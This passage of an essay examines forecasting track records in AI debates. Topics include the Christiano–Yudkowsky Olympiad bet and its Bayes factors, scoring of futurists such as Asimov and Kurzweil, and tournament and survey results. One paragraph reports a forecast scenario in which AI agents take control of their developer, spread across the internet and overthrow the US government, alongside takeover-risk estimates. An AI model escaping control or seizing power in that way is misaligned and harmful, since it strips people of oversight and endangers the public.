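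### Takeoff since the review

Yudkowsky has changed part of his account. He has said that he hadn't expected AI's abilities to grow so much without any self-improvement, and that AI might therefore stay at interesting levels below superintelligence for some time before a FOOM begins. He still expects a FOOM once an AI is well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it also means that AI's progress so far can't test his prediction.

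The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended something closer to the original scenario in *Foom and Doom* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from a type of AI that nobody has invented yet, not from bigger language models. This AI would learn more as the brain does and might need little computing power. He thought that once it did anything impressive, it might need no more than about 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. If he is right, we can't infer much from the 290 names on GPT-4's list about how many people it will take to build the dangerous system. But by the same reasoning, almost nothing language models do would count against Yudkowsky's scenario, short of becoming superintelligent themselves. The faster they improve, the less likely it is that some other design will become superintelligent first.

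Byrnes also corrected his account of the old argument. He had written that Christiano cited the small-team scenario as a failed prediction. After a reader pointed out that Christiano hadn't said it had failed, Byrnes wrote instead that Christiano cited it as evidence against Yudkowsky's "judgment and expertise".

Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research wouldn't by itself settle the debate either. This kind of feedback was central to Yudkowsky's theory, but Hanson never denied that AI might make growth very fast. He said at Jane Street that growth "could go more quickly on a world scale", and that the issue was how local it would be. Answering that requires comparing the leading company with its competitors.

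Who predicted better may depend partly on secrecy, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about in 2011. Hanson said that insights leak, while Yudkowsky said that an organisation willing to spend a bit more money can keep them secret, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. Hanson could be right that improvements are useful to other projects but still underestimate how long a company can hide them.

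Outsiders can measure how far the leading company is ahead of the others. In 2023 Habryka guessed that small groups would stay less than a year behind. If the lead grows from months to years as AI takes over more of the research, events will be moving towards Yudkowsky's scenario, even if the leader is a company with thousands of employees rather than a small team in a basement. If rivals keep catching up at the same rate while everyone speeds up, Hanson will have been right about the question they set out to debate.

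## How much one settled bet should shift trust

In 2021 Christiano asked Yudkowsky to put probabilities on events they disagreed about, because readers of an old debate can usually find a way to conclude that their favourite won, and he wanted a result that was harder to argue with. Their discussions that autumn produced one bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this twice the probability that Christiano did, and an AI achieved it in July 2025. Anyone who defers to either man now has to decide how much trust to move from one to the other.

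### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. He was frustrated at hearing that reality kept surprising people who reasoned as he did, and thought anyone who believed this should be able to name a future event that would surprise those people. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about finding a bet, because he expected that they would both look up the existing trend, say their own theory predicted it, and agree about next year.

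Yudkowsky's and Christiano's theories differed most about the last years before very powerful AI, so many of the events they considered would come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky named some that would count in Christiano's favour, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and thought $10 trillion models would come only after humanity had faced the main danger. He was willing to give a 25% chance to four straight years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and then the winnings would be of little use to him.

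They came closer with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof arriving before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year at one in three, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it above 90%. Yudkowsky wouldn't go that high, partly because he thought the world might end before a proof arrived. Christiano then said that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, and they moved on.

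The Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, came up in November, when Yudkowsky wondered whether he was more optimistic than Christiano about AI proving theorems. Christiano first said that an AI gold was significantly more than five years away, and soon put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. After somebody mentioned that Metaculus put the chance at about 8%, Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into it before saying how much more.

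Christiano then went through ten past Olympiads and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done. Gold looked unlikely in four, tough but possible in four, and within reach in two. Gold looked easier to win than he had expected, mainly because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and kept 4% for a narrower claim, that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He published both figures in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Both forecasts covered the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and the AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits.

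### One bit, or much less

The two men staked credibility instead of money. The Bayes factor gives the exchange rate, and a factor of 2 is one bit.

| | An AI wins gold | No AI wins gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Bayes factor | 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2 for Yudkowsky | 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1 for Christiano |
| Credit | 1 bit | about ⅛ of a bit |
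| Equal trust becomes | 67% Yudkowsky, 33% Christiano | 48% Yudkowsky, 52% Christiano |

Yudkowsky stood to gain about eight times as much as he could lose, which was fair because both men thought he would probably lose. By his own probabilities, each man could expect to gain only about a twentieth of a bit, so it would have taken at least twenty independent bets like this one for either to expect a full bit.

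The calculation also needs an exact number from each side. With "at least 16%", Yudkowsky could have claimed a higher number after a win and been held only to 16% after a loss. If he had believed 40%, gold would have shifted trust toward him by a factor of 5, and no gold would have shifted it away from him by a factor of about 1.5. Christiano asked him to name a higher figure in advance if he had one. After emailing him, Christiano treated the prediction as exactly 16%.

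Christiano at first wrote that if Yudkowsky won their bet, he should get twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought this far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, or 1.005 if Christiano won, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano mostly agreed, moved the sentence to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other".

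The factor of 2 is correct for choosing between two sets of probabilities, but a reader wants to choose between two theories of how AI will develop. The bet compared forecasts that each man had spent only a few hours on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the gap between 8% and 16% came from their theories, and a 50% chance that it was an accident of quick guessing and both theories implied 12%. The factor is then 0.14 ÷ 0.10, or 1.4. If the chance that the theories explain the gap is only 7%, the factor falls to about 1.05, which is the commenter's figure.

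Christiano had his own reasons to think the theories explained little of the bet's result. He had never worked on theorem proving, and he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for it. They mainly disagreed about whether progress stays smooth in crowded, valuable fields, whereas theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. In a May 2022 comment on Jotto999's post, he said he expected the result to be "mostly noise", though not worthless.

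The bet also did little to set Yudkowsky apart from other people. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would go even higher than Yudkowsky's 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more unusual opinion. Another commenter posted an estimate of 30%, and by the same arithmetic the result favors that person over Yudkowsky by a factor of nearly 2. Although Yudkowsky won the bet, he too had thought gold very unlikely, and his Brier score on the question is 0.71, compared with Christiano's 0.85. Anyone who had said 50% would have done better, with 0.25.

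The choice of factor matters when averaging estimates of extinction risk. A reader who gives equal weight to Yudkowsky's estimate of 99% and another researcher's estimate of 20% gets an average of about 60%. If a bet between the two researchers doubles Yudkowsky's relative weight, the average rises to 73%. With a factor of 1.05, it rises by only one percentage point. A 13-point rise is hard to justify by a bet about a school mathematics exam, and the smaller shift seems much more reasonable.

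### Gold without the sixth problem

Before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano explained how he would judge the result, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language, but had to submit one proof per problem and would get no partial credit. Its makers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

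Christiano also noticed that he and Yudkowsky had never agreed on an exact deadline, even though their bet had stated probabilities and a date. Yudkowsky had talked about the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI that existed before the Olympiad. Christiano thought he would have said 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and that would have cut the factor from 2 to 1.6.

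OpenAI announced its Olympiad result on Saturday 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed on Monday. Each had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) notes that both failed only on problem 6. The Olympiad's president confirmed DeepMind's score, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. The Manifold question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. One commenter on the original post wrote that they had by then lost track of what the disagreement had been about.

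In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) thought the result was not "super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem. Christiano's rule counted problem 6 as the hardest, but switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and the AIs failed to solve it. DeepMind's 2024 entry doesn't change this, because it took longer than the contest allows. The event Christiano gave a 4% chance therefore didn't happen, but he gains no credit over Yudkowsky, who never put a number on it. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, the result would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 1.04.

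The gold did not necessarily show anything new about AI. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had suggested that the solutions might reveal new creativity, "just not via the color of a medal". Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the mix of problems had, by bad luck, made the contest uninformative. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the first five problems at 5 to 25 and the sixth at 50, a level he had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring and one rated 40 the year before. The contest therefore had no problem hard enough for a success to be new but easy enough for one to be plausible. Epoch AI did credit the models with greater reliability, because they had solved all five with a single submission each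 and no logical gaps.

This argument is convincing about what people learned in July 2025, but the bet dates from February 2022. Anyone who believed Christiano then should have been surprised by 2025, even if most of the surprise came earlier, from DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 and the models that followed. Epoch AI's ratings do support Christiano's worry that gold depends partly on which problems come up. In a year with two hard problems, the same systems might have solved only four, which is enough for gold in some years but not others.

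AI has since gone far beyond competition problems. In 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the share of cases proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. That November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the whole hypothesis he had found with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The world economy had not begun to grow at a sustained 7% a year, so Yudkowsky would probably also have won the bet that he and Christiano considered in 2021. They might still have argued over whether the proof was "automated", since Alpöge, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), described guiding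 the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

### The updates Christiano promised

Christiano also said in advance how a gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and about 2.3. If he was consistent, a failure to win gold should have lowered the two probabilities only slightly, to about 24% and 28%, because he already expected that failure.

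He said he would move in the same direction but somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and didn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, since the gold came in one year out of four and neither company's AI solved problem 6. He didn't say how much less he would move. A factor of 1.5 instead of 2 or more would have put his probabilities at 33% for transformative AI by 2040 and 39% for a hard takeoff.

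The case for moving towards a hard takeoff had also weakened. Christiano had thought a gold would suggest that progress depended on where engineers put their effort, rather than on slow, smooth improvement in machine learning. But the winning systems were general language models, and OpenAI said it had done little work specific to the Olympiad. The mathematician David White, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the result had arrived "right on time" on a graph by METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. So a result that surprised most forecasters could also be a point on a smooth curve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and going from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress is the same.

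Christiano's forecasts have since moved much further than he promised. In November 2026, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarised Christiano's view as a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Such a system would count as transformative, so his probability for 2040 must now be far above 40%. He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

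Very little of this change can be due to the Olympiad. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) presents Christiano's new forecasts as a reaction to a METR report on how fast AI was accelerating AI research. The report is much more direct evidence about takeoff than any mathematics result.

Christiano's present view is harder to compare with the 50% he promised for a hard takeoff, because his new figures are for superintelligence and takeover, not for how the economy would grow before them. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes the scenario, in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that made it, spreads across the internet and overthrows the US government, possibly within 6 to 12 months. If world output then doubled in a single year, it would do so without first doubling over four years, whereas Christiano used to expect the four-year doubling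 to come first.

Yudkowsky published no matching list of updates. He and Soares published their book two months after the gold, and winning the bet gave him no reason to soften its argument. The two men still disagree considerably about the danger, though less than their old argument might suggest. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. A reader who defers to Christiano, who lost the bet, would therefore now be very worried too.

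### The hazards of betting in public

Under Jotto999's post, somebody asked why people with complicated, conflicting views don't bet like this more often. Christiano replied that it had been hard to find even one bet, and that he and Yudkowsky might both end up worse off for making it. Anyone who quickly states a probability knows there are probably good objections they haven't thought of. People also find it easier to hold a lost bet against someone than to take pride in a win.

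Christiano also mentioned adverse selection, which seems to have affected him. Anyone who makes many quick estimates will get a few badly wrong, and an opponent looking for the largest disagreement will tend to find those. The bet then tests a person's worst guesses instead of their typical ones. Christiano, who had taken part in the 2008 Olympiad, later thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard his own speciality would be for a machine, and that Yudkowsky had picked the point he disagreed with most. But Christiano didn't use this to explain away the loss. He had corrected much of the mistake within days by looking at old problems, and he said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

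People also tend to bet on questions that are easy to settle, even when other questions matter more. Christiano's proposal closest to the real dispute was that he would be surprised if a single clever idea soon improved AI as much as a fourfold increase in computing power. Yudkowsky expected more jumps of that size and thought this was a promising subject for a bet. However, they would have had to agree on which measurements counted, and they never made the bet. They bet on the Olympiad instead because it had a date, a marking scheme and a medal threshold.

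With so little at stake, neither man had much reason to prepare. Christiano remarked at the time that he would probably spend a few hours on research if this were one of a handful of bets. More bets would also have helped readers. Suppose the two had made eight independent bets at 8% and 16%, and Yudkowsky had won one of them. The combined factor in his favour would be 2 ÷ 1.095⁷, or about 1.06, so the weights readers give the two men would hardly have moved. But people would have talked about his one win and forgotten his seven losses.

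More bets help only if they are about different things. Imagine that Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet separately on OpenAI and on Google DeepMind, at the same odds. Yudkowsky would have won both bets within three days, but the second win would have added very little, because the two companies had trained similar kinds of model and solved the same five problems on the same exam. Multiplying the factors as if the wins were independent would give him 4 to 1, or 80% of the trust of a reader who began by trusting both men equally. Similarly, a reader who trusts Yudkowsky more because AI improved faster than most people expected has already counted much of the gold medal's one bit of evidence, since the medal is part of that progress.

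## Whether long-range predictions can be scored fairly

A bet settles one question, but judging a thinker's whole career usually means searching books and interviews for remarks about the future, most of them without a date or a probability, and deciding which came true. Two reviews did this for well-known writers in 2022 and reached opposite conclusions. One found that the writers had been right nearly half the time, while the other found that the best of the professional futurists had been right about 10% of the time. If differences in scoring explain most of that gap, an accuracy percentage for Yudkowsky or anyone else will mean little to a reader who doesn't know how the reviewer scored the predictions.

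### Three science-fiction writers

On 30 June 2022, Karnofsky published *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and warned against looking only at those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because he half-remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction" and looked it up. Arb ignored their fiction, so it scored them on predictions they weren't famous for. One reader still suspected a bias, since novelists whose futures soon looked ridiculous may never have become part of a Big Three.

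Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. It searched them for phrasings typical of predictions, read through them by hand, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology. Most of the rest had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. With contractors' help, it marked each prediction correct, incorrect, or ambiguous (which included near misses). It also rated difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each entry they got it to change.

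Karnofsky counted only predictions for at least 30 years ahead, which left 458. To calculate accuracy, he excluded the ambiguous ones and took the share of the rest that were correct. The table also includes a stricter figure, with every ambiguous prediction counted as wrong.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Accuracy (Karnofsky) | Accuracy if ambiguous means wrong | Accuracy on difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
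|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also expected ground traffic to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw people doing business from Tahiti as easily as from London, but many of his other correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting. Heinlein got credit for ruling out time travel. He also wrote in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was almost bound to be correct.

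Karnofsky concluded that the three had done "fine", or at least that nobody could call them clueless. Leech (2022) similarly wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky admitted that there was no clear benchmark for a good score, because getting half of one's predictions right is impressive only if they were hard. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the difficulty ratings, yet Asimov and Clarke were both more accurate on the predictions rated difficult than on their whole sets. This may be chance, since the samples are small. But the raters also knew the outcomes, and an odd detail probably looks more prescient once it has come true.

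The ranking of the three men is also less certain than it looks. If Asimov and Heinlein had been equally good at predicting, luck alone would produce an overall gap as large as theirs about one time in six. On difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17, and luck would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. Both calculations assume the predictions are independent, which they aren't.

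Karnofsky wanted to know whether the writers had made non-obvious predictions that sometimes came true. He considered self-awareness about uncertainty a separate matter, and did not ask Arb to record how confident the writers were. But disputes about Yudkowsky are mostly about his confidence. Counting confidence changes how one reads a study of *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in which about 45% of the forecasts came true. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy took them to be 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts, and so called them grossly overconfident. At 90% confidence, their average Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they could have had by saying 50% every time. Karnofsky saw the same 45% as a respectable hit rate that Kahn and Wiener had presented badly.

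### Arguing over Heinlein

Readers on LessWrong soon disputed individual verdicts. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, and a reader objected that Sputnik flew only eight years later. The person who collected the data replied that Heinlein was describing an elderly aunt who had retired to the Moon, so he must have meant travel for ordinary people. The reader found a copy of the essay and agreed that the passage supported that reading.

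The same reader thought Arb had been too lenient elsewhere. Heinlein predicted that a single electronic "brain" would control all the aircraft over a continent, and Arb had marked this correct, apparently because autopilots exist. The data collector accepted the criticism and changed the verdict to ambiguous, though the reader still considered it a complete miss. They never agreed on what Heinlein meant by a third prediction, that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. The data collector thought he meant cheap tickets for consumers, while the reader thought he meant that the technology would be available to anyone willing to pay to develop it.

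Each of these verdicts moves Heinlein's overall score by less than two percentage points, and the alleged mistakes go in both directions, so a large sample can contain many of them and still give a roughly accurate score. But each verdict matters much more in a short list. Changing one verdict among Garfinkel's six examples would move Yudkowsky's score by 17 points, and people contested at least four of the six.

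### A stricter marker

Dan Luu, a programmer, published a much harsher review later in 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written. He counted near misses as misses and didn't count statements that something "may" happen as predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu couldn't score several others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

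Luu then added some people he remembered as good predictors, and acknowledged that this could bias his comparison. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right. Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet Yudkowsky that the world wouldn't end by 2030, reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. He won mostly by taking the safe side against people who had made rash claims, so his perfect record would not help anyone predict a big change.

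Luu did this because hardly anyone who makes predictions for decades ahead has been doing it long enough to have a record. He wanted to know which methods had worked, so that readers could look for them in people writing today. His poor predictors typically applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything, knew their subjects superficially, and did not study their own failures. The better ones knew a field deeply and judged their own predictions harshly. Yegge, for example, thought Luu's readers had been too generous to him. Luu illustrated careless faith in ever-faster computers by quoting the documentation for Flare, the abandoned programming language that Garfinkel had also held against Yudkowsky.

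This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it comes from about a dozen people, and Luu picked the successful ones from memory. Yegge also had an easier job, because he was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead in his own industry, while Kurzweil was making predictions in fields from medicine to music, often further ahead. Luu answered that futurists do badly on near-term predictions too. Yudkowsky would get a mixed result by Luu's standards, since he has relied on one big idea for decades but has also studied AI risk for longer than almost anyone else.

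### Where the gap comes from

Kurzweil is the only person whom both Karnofsky and Luu discussed, and his score depends heavily on who does the scoring. Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy. Luu checked a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's associates had cited to support this figure, and counted 4 correct predictions out of 59. Karnofsky relied on volunteers who had assessed the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, they rated about as many predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but for 2019 they rated almost three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true. Karnofsky called this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

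Luu complained that the 2019 figures added up all the volunteers' ratings, which did not show what share of the predictions was true because volunteers could skip any they liked. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of 105 were plainly true. But averaging can also distort the results. If four volunteers rate a prediction true (1 on their scale) and one rates it false (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging makes plain failures rarer too. Only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) averaged close to false, compared with the 52% that Karnofsky reported from the same ratings.

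For the science-fiction writers, three differences in procedure matter.

| | Arb and Karnofsky | Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they scored | Novelists, on their nonfiction | Professional futurists, then a few predictors he remembered |
| Near misses | Left out of the calculation | Wrong |
| Vague claims, or claims that something "may" happen | Often counted | Usually left out |

The treatment of near misses is the easiest to check. Counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong lowers the three writers' combined accuracy from 44% to 37%, still far above 10%. Vagueness probably matters more. Luu found that Arb had given Asimov full marks for two things he would have left out: a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and a prediction that human irresponsibility would make pollution more apparent.

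But a strict marker would have to throw out about 139 of Arb's 171 correct verdicts, and keep every incorrect and ambiguous one, to bring the combined score down to 10%. Luu didn't suggest that so many were bad. He accepted that the three novelists would still beat his futurists by a good margin if near misses counted against them. So the choice of people probably explains much of the gap. Someone who makes a living from exciting predictions has reason to make wilder ones than a novelist writing an essay about communications satellites. Nobody has marked both groups by the same rules, so we can't say exactly how much of the gap this explains.

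Karnofsky and Luu also wanted the scores for different purposes. Karnofsky was answering people who think long-range prediction is hopeless, and a 40% success rate on non-obvious claims is enough to refute them. Luu was asking whether to rely on a particular futurist. Even a 7% success rate might be useful if the successes were bold, but Kurzweil's successes tended to be dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants.

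They disagreed most about what the scores imply for AI. Karnofsky thought forecasts of transformative AI deserved more trust than Asimov's casual remarks, because researchers had spent thousands of hours on them, trained themselves in calibration and stated probabilities. One reader expected the opposite, because people writing official-looking reports try to seem respectable, which can make them less accurate. Luu objected that the main model behind these forecasts depended mostly on a guess about how much cheaper computing would become. The model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computers stopped improving and 88% if computing power were free. He thought attaching probabilities to such a guess added nothing of substance.

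Luu was right about how fragile the model was, but he also suspected Karnofsky of slanting the evidence towards early dates. The model's middle estimate was 2055, and the Metaculus forecast for general AI is now around 2030, so if the model was wrong, its estimate was probably too late.

### Letting a language model do the marking

Garfinkel's critics wanted to see other researchers' records beside Yudkowsky's, but that would take a lot of work, since scoring three writers' predictions took eight weeks. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage, tested in 2025 whether language models could do part of the job. Spicer gave two OpenAI models a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored. He asked them to list its predictions about technology and to award 2 points for a clear success, 1 for an ambiguous case or near miss, and 0 for a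 clear failure. He didn't use Brier scores, because Asimov had given no probabilities.

The older model, GPT-4o, found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. The reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17. In a run that Spicer considered typical, the model listed 15 predictions to Arb's 14. Ten of Arb's predictions matched one of the model's, and seven of those ten got the same score. The model missed two predictions about birth rates, probably because it didn't classify them as technological. It also missed predictions of a space station and a return to the Moon, which Spicer thought it had merged with other claims about space.

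Ten comparisons is a very small sample, so with seven matches the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, and expected to reach about 90% agreement by giving it more examples. Agreement that high would show that a model can imitate Arb, which is useful for scoring many people in the same way, but not that Arb was right. The model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's initially, and somebody could presumably train it to score like Luu instead.

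Asimov's article was also an easy test, because he said fairly openly what he expected to happen. Spicer did not know whether the method would work on texts that only imply their predictions, as much of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky does. He also did not automate collecting the texts, which had taken Arb five of its eight weeks. But consistent marking may matter more here than perfect marking. If the same harsh marker marked everything Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hanson had written, its harshness would affect all three, and a reader could still compare them.

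In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* (2025), Spicer asked other people whom to score next, and the suggestions included Yudkowsky and Christiano. A model scoring Yudkowsky's predictions has probably been trained on many arguments about whether he was right, which was not a problem with Asimov's article. Removing his name would help a little, but his style is easy to recognise.

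### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts with probabilities and deadlines avoid most of these arguments, but they take years to resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risk, both because of this delay and because it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term ones. From June to October that year, 169 people took part in a tournament designed partly to look for such a connection. The participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another.

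By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
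| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad is almost the same as the 8% Christiano gave in the bet he lost, so his forecast was typical for an expert in 2022. Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' figure, although the questions may have had different conditions.

Multiplying the four Bayes factors in the table gives the experts an advantage of about 65 to 1. But the four results overlap heavily, and if they amount to a single piece of evidence, the factor is closer to 3. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now trust the experts more about the next few years of AI progress, but by a factor of less than 65.

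The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and energy, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about energy. A high score on AI questions may therefore partly reflect a tendency to expect every technology to arrive early. That tendency can also lead to errors, as in Yudkowsky's old forecast for nanotechnology.

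Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

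The institute then compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the best forecasters had been much more or much less worried about extinction than the worst, a newcomer would have had some reason to move towards their view. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

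A weak link could have escaped notice. A score from 38 questions contains a lot of luck, and luck shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. Suppose it was 0.25 and the true correlation between skill and worry was 0.3. The expected correlation between scores and worry would be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, and with 169 people the institute would have had only about an even chance of distinguishing that from zero. So the result rules out a strong link between accuracy and worry, but not a modest one.

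*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about whether computers could have minds, found a similar result by comparing people's beliefs with how well they had guessed their colleagues' answers. Of about 50 correlations, four were statistically significant, when chance alone would be expected to produce two or three. But guessing what colleagues think is a different skill from predicting events, and according to the survey report, it may depend mostly on knowing who else took part.

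### A one-year survey

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers.

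| Question | Latest value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
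| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was very good on two of the benchmarks and fairly good on two more, but much worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, although the forecasters were probably expecting faster progress than nearly anyone else. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

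Even here, scoring required judgement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks during the year, so nobody could score the question about it. The RE-Bench result came from one Google model on five of the seven tasks, and a rival model might have done better. The organisers also updated some of the starting figures a few weeks after the survey opened, so people who answered early had older information. By then, a new OpenAI model had raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which makes a forecast of 40% much less impressive from a late respondent. A strict marker could still dispute these results, but over much smaller points than whether Heinlein meant tourists.

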